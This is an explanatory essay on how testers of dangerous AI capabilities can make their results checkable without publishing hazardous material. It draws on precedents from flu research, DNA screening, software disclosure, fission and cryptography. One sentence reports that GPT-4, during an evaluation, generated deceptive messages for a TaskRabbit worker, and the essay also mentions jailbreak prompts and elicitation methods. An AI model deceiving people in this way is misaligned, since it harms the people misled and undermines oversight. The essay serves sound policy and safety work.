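# Shared standards for testing dual-use AI: making results checkable without publishing hazardous detail

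## Why results on dangerous AI capabilities are hard to share

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that has legitimate uses but could also help cause serious harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them but also helps criminals exploit them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the dual-use capabilities that testers need to assess. AI companies and government bodies such as the national AI safety institutes already test for such capabilities, and many of the results appear in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which developers publish alongside new models.

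*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the results of dangerous-capability tests should inform whether a developer trains a model, how it releases the model, what it tells outsiders and how tightly it secures the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, adds that governments need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. Results can support these decisions only if someone other than the developer can check them, but checking requires materials, some of which could help an attacker.

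### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a common type of test with a fixed set of items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Each item is a question or task with its reference answer or scoring rule.

A fictional benchmark has 240 short-answer questions on laboratory troubleshooting. Each describes a failed experiment and asks for the likely cause. The makers publish 40 practice questions so that anyone can see the format, and withhold the other 200, which cover five topics with 40 questions each. A model answers 130 of the 200 correctly, or 65%. Seven separate pieces of information underlie that score, and someone checking it would value them differently than an attacker would.

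| Piece | What a checker gains | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Items (the 200 questions) | Can judge whether the questions measure the claimed skill, and can put them to the model again | A list of problems that experts think matter; material for training another model |
| Reference answers | Can find wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key | Expert-checked solutions to those problems |
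| Scoring rule | Can see whether the marking was strict or lenient | Little, unless the rule spells out the correct content |
| Elicitation (the prompts, tools and extra training used to bring out the model's best performance) | Can tell a weak model from a weak attempt at testing it | A method for drawing the same ability out of a similar model |
| Model outputs (the 200 written answers) | Can mark them again | Usable advice, in the 130 correct answers |
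| Item-level results (right or wrong, question by question) | Can recount, and can see whether one topic drives the score | Knowledge of where the model is reliable |
| Summary score (130 of 200) | Can compare models, or compare a model with human experts | A rough sign that the model is worth trying |

Testers can publish the number of questions and a general account of the marking with little risk, because these details help a checker a lot but are almost useless to an attacker. Elicitation methods are harder to share. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it, or that safety filters blocked the answers, and readers cannot tell which without knowing something about the elicitation. But publishing a good elicitation method could help attackers, because it may work on other models too.

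One piece of information can also make another more hazardous. A list of the hidden test questions that a model answered correctly is of little use to someone who cannot see the questions. If the questions leak a year later, anyone who has the list can use it to see what the model can do for its user.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

A result is reproducible if another team can get it using the same materials and method. But people use the word for four different checks, which require different parts of the benchmark and catch different errors.

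The most demanding check is to rerun the same test. A second team puts the same 200 questions to the same model, with the same elicitation, and should get a score near 130, though rarely exactly 130, because most models' answers vary from run to run. But the second team may not be able to test the same model. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of what models reveal about biomedical risks under adversarial prompting, distinguishes reproducing the benchmark and its statistics from reproducing the system under test, which depends on the provider keeping the same version and safeguards in place. If a rerun gives 110, the first team may have made a mistake, or the company may have added a filter since. Even with a public benchmark, a second team can end up running a different test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark,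 that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so a rerun with the published version would not have repeated OpenAI's test.

A second team can rebuild a similar test from a good written specification alone, writing 200 new questions of the same kind without seeing the hidden ones. This check is coarse, even if both sets are fair samples from the same pool of possible questions. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The scores will differ by more than nine points by chance about one time in twenty, so a result of 57% on the rebuilt test would not contradict the original 65%. However, rebuilding can reveal that the model had already seen the original questions in training, which a rerun cannot, because the model's score should then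 fall on new questions. Rebuilding also creates a second set of sensitive questions that somebody must guard.

A third team might only recompute the score from stored outputs, marking the 200 written answers against the key and adding up the results. If the key is clear, the team should get 130 or very close to it, and it will catch careless marking and bad arithmetic. It cannot tell whether the answers came from the model named in the report. Some recounts don't need the full text. *BioDisclose* withholds one class of complete outputs from open release because their ordered, technical content may exceed what a reader needs to reproduce the aggregate findings.

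The last check is confirmation by a trusted outside body, which sees the withheld material and states that the test took place as described. The public receives only that statement and perhaps a hash, a short code computed from the withheld text that can later show that nobody altered it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) reports that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. This check exposes the least of the four, but the public must rely on the competence and independence of a body whose work it cannot inspect.

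Early attempts to define reproducibility for AI developers did not separate rerunning an evaluation from rebuilding it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of openness. It counted an evaluation as reproducible if the data were public, or if the developer described them well enough for an outsider to construct a "reasonable facsimile". The developer also had to describe the protocol well enough to resolve any discrepancy with its own results. The index acknowledged that no consensus standard existed, and a developer that could not make an evaluation reproducible might still earn the point by explaining why. That leniency is understandable for hazardous tests, but an explanation for secrecy does not let outsiders verify the results.

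Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, tightened the rule and required public code and prompts. This is much clearer. It also leaves rerunning as the only recognised sense. Read strictly, the fictional benchmark would fail because of its 200 hidden questions, even if a government institute had repeated the whole test and obtained the same 130. (The index does give separate credit for disclosing which outside parties evaluated a model.)

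### How true information can do harm

The philosophy paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious case is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But a general idea can also be hazardous, because a capable developer may work out the details alone, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible encourages others to try.

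Bostrom's attention hazard is easier to overlook. It is the risk of pointing people to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An attacker has too many possible ways of doing harm to explore them all, so anything that marks out the promising ones saves effort. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Benchmarks of dangerous capabilities fit this description closely. Even without the questions, the five topic names in the fictional benchmark would show which areas its makers thought worth testing. The common defence that "it is all in the textbooks anyway" therefore addresses only part of the risk.

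Secrecy can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Publishing 190 of the fictional benchmark's 200 questions and blacking out ten would show everyone which ten to look for, and would reveal more than withholding all 200 under one rule.

Bostrom named these harms but deliberately left open how common or serious any of them are. Shevlane and colleagues came closer to the practical case by listing four hazards of evaluation itself.

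Their first hazard is that testing may spread the capabilities under test. It can do so through four channels:

- Results may show that a new kind of attack works, which could draw investment into it.
- Datasets allow others to fine-tune a model, that is, to give it further training on the very problems in the test.
- Elicitation techniques may transfer to similar models. The paper urges most caution where a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find.
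- Trained models are a risk in themselves where researchers have deliberately built a dangerous one in order to study it.

The second hazard is competitive pressure. A developer that learns of a rival's strong results before release may rush out its own model and cut back on safety work. The third is superficial safety. If developers train on the tests, by accident or on purpose, a good result no longer shows that a model is safe. The fourth is harm during the test, which has little to do with publication. The paper's example is an evaluation of GPT-4 in which testers used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

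These arguments rest on mechanism and analogy. The paper gives no case of an attacker using a published benchmark, and it leaves the size of the risk open. Shevlane and colleagues advise caution in sharing results, whereas *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a mutual interest in warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, and limits its concern to methods that draw out more dangerous capabilities. The two positions are compatible if the warning is brief, because a government can learn that a model passed the threshold without anyone learning the technique.

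### Three motives for secrecy

Besides preventing misuse, keeping test material private helps avoid contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Developers train models on text from the web, so questions posted online can easily end up in the next training set. If 60 of the 200 hidden questions leak and a later model with the same real ability memorises them, it will get all 60 right, plus about 91 of the remaining 140, and score 151 instead of 130. Readers would see dangerous capability rise from 65% to more than 75% when it had not changed. In a test of good behaviour, contamination instead makes a model look safer than it is.

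Outsiders can seldom rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers and auditors keep some evaluations private to avoid such overlap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards, gives two reasons not to publish exact prompts. Publishing them may make misuse easier, and it makes it harder to establish that nobody trained a model on them.

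Commercial interest is another reason to withhold details. A firm's prompts, testing software and unreleased models may be valuable to its rivals, a risk that Bostrom lists separately as an intellectual property hazard. Companies do not always separate this motive from their other reasons for secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers often defend secrecy by claiming that disclosure would undermine their market position and endanger society. The STREAM standard likewise exempts national security risks and proprietary methods in the same sentence. Each exemption may be fair, but a reader told only that details are "sensitive" cannot tell which one applies.

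The motive for withholding matters because each motive covers different information and lasts for a different length of time. The risk of misuse justifies withholding hazardous questions, their answers, correct outputs and powerful elicitation methods, but not harmless questions. This justification may last as long as the information stays dangerous. The risk of contamination justifies withholding all unpublished questions and answers, even harmless ones, and any output that reveals them, but only until the makers retire the benchmark. It does not justify withholding the name of the model version or the number of runs. Commercial interest may justify withholding a firm's own prompts and tools, but hardly questions that an outside group wrote, and this justification weakens considerably once the product is on sale.

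Suppose the developer in the example publishes "65%" and withholds everything else on grounds of safety. The risk of misuse could well justify withholding the questions, the key and the 130 correct answers, but it does not justify omitting how many questions there were, who marked the answers or whether safety filters were active during the test. None of the three motives rules out showing the material to a vetted checker who is bound to keep it confidential. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), drawn from discussions within an industry body of AI developers, accordingly includes a middle tier for trusted experts, between full publication and no disclosure.

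## How other fields have published hazardous research

Biologists, physicists, cryptographers and computer security researchers have produced results that were useful to the public but dangerous if misused. They have tried removing the details, sharing them with only a few colleagues, and delaying publication until the weakness was fixed. The closest parallel to AI testing is a dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. The reviewers wanted to publish the conclusions and share the details only with trusted experts, but they found that nobody had built a system for doing so.

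### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu kills many of the people known to catch it but seldom spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams reported mutations that let the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent adviser to the US government on dual-use research, reviewed both papers before publication.

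The board, which could advise against publication but not forbid it, recommended in December 2011 that the journals print the papers without certain details. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), written after a second review, explains that scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so health authorities needed to be warned that it could. But the details would have enabled others to make such a virus. The board also feared an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report by an infectious disease news service. Under the board's plan, the public would learn the conclusion and only selected scientists would receive the rest, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains.

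Someone had to choose those scientists, send them the details and bind them to secrecy, but no one was responsible for doing so. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut the papers on condition that the US government develop a mechanism for this. By the end of March 2012 the board was still asking the government for one. The board wrote that such a mechanism raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues", but did not list them.

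The circumstances suggest some of the obstacles to sharing the details only with vetted readers. The people who needed them were researchers and health officials around the world, including in countries where the virus was endemic, and no single government could vet them all or punish a leak. One of the two papers came from a Dutch laboratory, and the Dutch government later applied its own export-control law to it. There was also very little time. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes the biologist Richard Ebright, who pointed out that the security concerns came up only on the eve of publication. The board could hardly have designed a worldwide vetting system before the journals went to press.

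In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a technical meeting on the studies. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and the participants favoured publication. The authors then revised their papers, and the US health department reconvened the NSABB in a closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

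The majority concluded that the mutations in the Fouchier paper did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority concluded that the modified viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the strain they came from. The majority also expected knowledge of the mutations to improve flu surveillance in animals and people. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread, and that watching for laboratory mutations might distract from the natural ones. The majority also worried that other countries might think the United States was hiding information that mattered to their health.

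Outsiders cannot fully judge whether the board was right to change its mind. The public could read its votes and reasons, but the board relied partly on unpublished data about the spread of the virus in the wild and on a classified security briefing.

When NIH accepted the advice on 20 April, the Dutch government was still using its export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the redaction advice had kept the details from most scientists for about half a year. There was no way to share the details selectively, so the practical choice was to publish them or withhold them from the people who could use them for defence. Some of the twelve might have preferred to share Fouchier's details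 with a limited group, since both camps agreed that the government urgently needed a way to do so.

The US government issued new rules at about the same time. They required funding agencies to review dual-use risks earlier and allowed them to ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw the money. Ebright welcomed the early review but criticised the lack of independent oversight. The board already knew of these rules when it called for a sharing mechanism, so it evidently did not think they met the need.

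### The protein data held by IBBIS

Thirteen years later, a *Science* paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues came with the kind of system the NSABB had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence. The researchers found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite proteins of concern so that the software no longer recognised them.

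Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, describes how the team handled the discovery. The team began the work in late 2023, spent ten months in confidence with partners testing the screening systems and preparing patches, and published only once the patches were in wide use. The researchers had sent their sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that each patched version missed only a few percent. The researchers acknowledge that detection remains incomplete, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

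The original study was done entirely on computers, so it did not establish that the rewritten proteins would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They concluded that design tools cannot yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both keeps its activity and escapes screening. This lowers the hazard of the withheld sequences today, but it is weak evidence of what better tools could do.

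The authors decided what to withhold after consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full openness to make the work reproducible, while others urged restraint. The authors chose controlled access, run by the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and the editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

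IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by potential hazard. Microsoft describes the tiers only in outline, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software pipelines. A researcher who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If the committee approves, the researcher signs a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material, and then receives it.

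The terms set no fixed release date, but they allow IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides and to transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer do the work. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the programme in perpetuity. These provisions address some of the problems that defeated the plan for the flu papers. An organisation is responsible for the data and has money to manage it, and a private contract avoids the need to settle in advance which government is in charge. However, a contract cannot undo a leak, and it can be enforced only against people who can be identified and sued.

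It is still hard to say whether the system works well. Microsoft's account describes it at its start, gives no figures for requests, approvals or refusals, and does not mention any outside team that has used the data to repeat the study. Anyone who wanted to copy the design would need such figures to judge whether the committee screens applicants strictly enough to provide security and answers them quickly enough to make the study reproducible. The account also does not specify whether the secrecy agreement allows researchers to publish errors they find in the restricted data, which they would need to know before signing.

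Microsoft nevertheless offers the arrangement as a model for dual-use research in other fields. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers a related step, managing access to the AI tools themselves.

### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Wittmann's team borrowed its practice of patching first from computer security, where it is known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program privately tells the vendor (the company or group that maintains the program) and sets a publication date, commonly ninety days later. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users, and the finder then publishes the details. If the vendor misses the date, a strict finder publishes anyway. The finder therefore usually controls the timing, and the public waits a few months for the details.

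The argument for a deadline is that the vendor pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the risk of delay, so a vendor that expects permanent secrecy has little reason to hurry. But a finder who publishes before the fix is ready may give attackers what they need to exploit the flaw.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, advises finders and vendors to state their disclosure policies openly and to ask when the flaw will be made public as soon as a report arrives. Some finders set a fixed deadline with no exceptions, while others negotiate. CERT/CC also warns that an agreed date binds only the people who agreed to it. An attacker may discover the same flaw before then.

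There is some evidence that vendors fix software flaws faster when the flaws are made public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, another source of data on software flaws. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, so about 24 vendors would patch a public flaw for every 10 that would patch a secret one. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC did not handle, and the researchers suggest this may be because the centre had closer contact with vendors and its analysis was valuable.

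These figures depend on how well the study's statistical model allows for possible differences between flaws that become public and flaws that stay private. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted data from the same study, covering 2001 to 2003, and contrasted the result with the popular belief that publicity makes vendors hurry. The plot does not adjust for the severity of the flaw or the type of vendor, so it does not refute the original estimate, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact number. The study compared public flaws with private ones, but did not compare a 90-day deadline with a shorter one or none. It seems reasonable to infer that vendors also respond to the threat of publicity, but the study did not measure this.

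A patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis of how fast attackers exploited flaws and how fast defenders patched them over 15 months. Attackers were ahead in about nine of those months and defenders in six. The timing of published attack code could give either side the advantage.

The danger of a software flaw shrinks as users update, and eventually publishing it does more good than harm because other programmers can learn from the mistake. But Wittmann's team waited for the patches and still kept its sequences restricted afterwards, because the patched screening misses some of them and any sequence that codes for a working toxin would still do so however good the screening became.

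### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Deadlines and access committees both assume that researchers will cooperate. Nuclear physicists had to win that cooperation from scratch, and their first attempt failed.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) draws on private papers and interviews to reconstruct Leo Szilard's effort to keep nuclear fission research secret. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms can split. Physicists still had to find out whether the splitting atoms release neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the answer to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told him "Nuts!", but later agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues.

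Szilard's circle proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to prove when they made their discoveries, and that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the work would stay secret but agreed to help. The editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American physics papers, also knew about the plan.

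The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Joliot refused in early April 1939, and Weart lists several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They feared that if others published first, they would struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. They doubted that anyone could keep Germany and the Soviet Union from obtaining the circulating manuscripts. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and an inaccurate American press release had led the French to think the main result was already public. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French believed the Americans were already publishing.

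Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes began in both countries. The news may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

The second attempt at secrecy succeeded because the war had changed people's minds. In early 1940 Szilard withheld a paper of his own, and Columbia then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published a letter in the *Physical Review* that revealed a step towards what became plutonium. Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped settle the argument over secrecy.

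Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a committee of the National Research Council to set up a review system. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. Its members exchanged the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, and the government had played no part in running it.

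Official wartime secrecy later replaced voluntary secrecy. The *Physical Review* did not print the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to a *Physical Review Focus* history quoted in karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld* on the news site Slashdot.

Weart thinks that the silence about carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work in a reactor, so they turned to a rare form of hydrogen but never obtained enough of it. Nobody can test Weart's claim, since it depends on what the Germans would have done with a paper they never saw. The silence also hindered Allied scientists. French physicists who escaped to England had settled on the same rare material, and the British followed them.

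### The review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the science of codes, had long been a government matter when university researchers took it up in the 1970s. Their work alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineering society by letter that a forthcoming conference might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, but Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers for them because the university's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a prosecution.

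In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982) describes its proposal in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes it requested as far as it could. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two appointed by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or comply. The group considered a compulsory system and rejected it, partly because its members, who had not sought security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

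One member, George Davida, opposed any restraint. He argued that reviewers could not easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. In 1978, the Patent Office had banned him from discussing his own encryption device for about two months without giving a reason.

Early accounts of the results conflict. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that went through the procedure by 1982. The NSA objected to only two, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, declared the system a failure and quoted the writer James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Fewer than 100 cryptography papers appeared each year, so 46 is a sizeable number. But the Massachusetts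 Institute of Technology already routinely sent all its cryptography research to the NSA, so the count may include papers the NSA would have received anyway. Nobody seems to have reported how many eligible papers the NSA never saw, which we would need to know to settle the question.

The procedure lasted about a decade. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) interviewed Bobby Inman for a magazine history of the dispute. Inman, who had run the NSA when it began, said that the review "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He also said that the harm he had feared was smaller than he expected, because foreign users were slow to adopt the new codes. By then he was as worried about weak security in private computer systems as Hellman had been in the 1970s.

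The fission committee and the NSA review made similar requests of researchers, but physicists had stronger reasons to comply. They largely agreed about who the enemy was, and by June 1940 they could see the German army defeating France. Fellow physicists ran the review and protected the authors' claims to priority. Cryptographers had to trust an agency that had an interest in keeping some codes weak and often could not explain its objections. Publishing cryptography also helped defenders, since banks and businesses needed good codes and a withheld paper could leave them exposed. Both systems could miss hazardous papers because they relied on authors to recognise what was sensitive. The Berkeley physicists had not done so, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be missed for the same reason.

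### What carries over to AI

For AI tests, the most important difference among these cases is whether anyone can remove the danger once the information is out. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies.

| Published information | Can anyone remove the danger later? | What would justify full release? |
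|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Mostly, once users install the fix | A fix in wide use, or a deadline that the vendor has missed |
| A prompt that gets past the safeguards of a hosted model | Often, though a reworded prompt may still work | A tested change to the safeguards |
| Sequences that escape DNA screening | Partly, since patched screening still misses some | Much better screening, or good evidence that the sequences do not work |
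| A biological fact that enables harm | No, although a defence may reduce the harm | An effective defence, or a finding that the hazard was overestimated |
| A method for drawing dangerous help from an open-weight model | No, for copies already downloaded | Evidence that the help adds little to what people can already do |

Coordinated disclosure therefore suits the second row well. A tester can tell the company about the prompt, allow time for a repair and then publish. It suits the test materials much less. Suppose the model in the fictional laboratory benchmark runs on its developer's computers, and the developer adds a filter that makes it refuse all 200 hidden questions. The 130 correct answers from the earlier run would still be just as useful to an attacker, and another company's model might still produce them. A rule that released those answers after 90 days would force publication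 even though there was no repair to wait for. It would also spoil the questions, because later models could train on them. Setting a date to review the decision makes more sense than setting a date for release, and the IBBIS terms come close to this by allowing declassification when the risk subsides.

Testers can also use disclosure deadlines to press AI developers to act. A tester who reports that a model gives dangerous help can set a date for announcing that the problem exists, and keep the questions and answers private after that date. This preserves some of the pressure that deadlines put on software vendors, but how much is uncertain, because the evidence comes from publicity about software flaws that vendors could fix. An AI developer may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model without damaging useful ones.

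AI testers can prepare for this problem earlier than the NSABB could in the flu case, when the papers were already written. Testers know from the start that a test of dangerous capabilities will produce sensitive material, so before running it they can find someone to hold that material, draft the agreements and choose the reviewers.

Voluntary secrecy is harder to transfer to AI. Wallerstein thought cryptography was an unusually easy case, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, a technically competent agency that used the work itself, and very few problem papers. AI has far more researchers, in many countries, and some of them release open-weight models. Joliot's laboratory defeated the 1939 secrecy plan on its own, and one team that publishes a powerful elicitation method could similarly undo the restraint of the others. Withholding may still delay the spread of a method,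 as it delayed the spread of research in 1940, but testers should not assume that a secret will last because their own group has agreed to keep it.

The fission plan made it easier for scientists to join by letting them prove when they had made a discovery without revealing it. Hashes now do this without a journal editor, and Anthropic uses them in a public ledger of software vulnerabilities. Hashes protect credit, but someone must still decide what to withhold. Cryptographers did not trust the NSA to make that decision, and readers of a model report have a similar reason for doubt when the developer alone decides what to leave out.

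A narrow rule can ease some of that distrust. Pierce compared earlier attempts at voluntary censorship in the United States and found mixed results. The press rules of the First World War largely failed because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. A 1954 scheme to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also had little effect. The Office of Censorship, created in 1941, then issued a short wartime code that identified the types of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. The war surely helped, but it also helped that editors could tell from the code what it covered.

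## Deciding what to publish, share with a few or keep back

Editors followed the wartime censorship code partly because they could look up what it covered. AI testers need a similar list for their own material before a result gives anyone a reason to hide something. Recent proposals each supply part of a method for writing one, and together they amount to six steps.

1. List every artifact, meaning every separate thing that the test uses or produces. Testers rarely forget the questions and scores. They more easily forget the instructions to graders, the notes on which prompts failed, and the threat model, an account of who might misuse the model and how. If an artifact mixes harmless and hazardous parts, list the parts separately.
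2. Ask what the artifact adds to what an attacker can already find. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* distinguishes information that merely documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This takes a subject expert, who should also count the labour an attacker saves when someone else has collected scattered facts in one place.
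3. Assume the worst realistic use. Most people who download a set of laboratory questions will be students or model developers, but the decision depends on the rare reader who is neither.
4. Assign a tier: public, shared with approved people, or private.
5. Name who may see it. "Trusted researchers" is too vague to enforce. *BioDisclose* asks applicants to state their purpose, intended use, institution and plan for handling the data, and it may give them only the smallest subset that the purpose requires.
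6. Set a date or an event for review, such as the benchmark's retirement or the arrival of a better defence.

Nobody can directly measure how much effort an artifact would save an attacker, so it matters a lot who makes the judgement. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a committee of at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external subject expert. For each restriction, the members sign a form that states who could misuse the artifact and how, how likely and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure they chose, and when they will review the decision. If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.

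A public log then records the kinds of artifact withheld, the review date and the signatories' names. Anyone may contest a restriction, the committee's independence or an overdue review, and a new committee with at least half its members replaced hears the challenge. However, the lead researcher sits on the committee, and a company's internal safety team can replace the external expert for less consequential claims. Navaie also gives no evidence that the committee has been tried, since the audit of eight papers in the same work tested a scoring rubric.

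### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published tiers for sharing information about tests of biological capability. It lists 18 kinds of information, and for eight of them the tier depends on the test result.

| Tier | Usual contents | Contents that may change tier with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; evaluation methods in outline; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
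| Trusted networks | Evaluation methods in depth | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; "model enhancements", the Forum's term for elicitation |
| Private | Data used to train a model for a biology benchmark; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

The Forum's rule is to share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard, though much is still public. A benchmark report should include one example question, if necessary without a detail such as the name of the virus.

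The "trusted networks" tier covers government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party intermediaries, so an artifact in it could reach a developer's competitors and suppliers. The "private" tier is narrower, but the developer, the evaluator and national security bodies may all still see a vulnerability if they need it to make a decision.

A test's result can change which tier a detail belongs in. Reports normally name the tested model, for example, but the Forum advises against this if the test found a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. It makes an exception for models already available to the public, because outside security experts may then help. The vulnerability itself can be shared with more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A preset time makes little sense for an open-weight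 model, because copies already downloaded stay unfixed.

Publication decisions that depend on a test's result can also reveal that result. If developers name the model only when the result is harmless, readers will learn that a missing name means an alarming result. Testers can reduce this problem by writing down in advance what they will publish for each range of results.

The Forum called the tiers preliminary and expected to refine them. Its list of publications, with entries up to July 2026, includes the original brief but no revision.

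### Elicitation and claims that a model lacks a capability

Many of the experts behind the Forum's brief wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but others feared misuse. The brief therefore suggests publishing how much effort went into elicitation, such as the hours spent, and general principles, such as the use of tools, while sharing further detail only within trusted networks or keeping it private.

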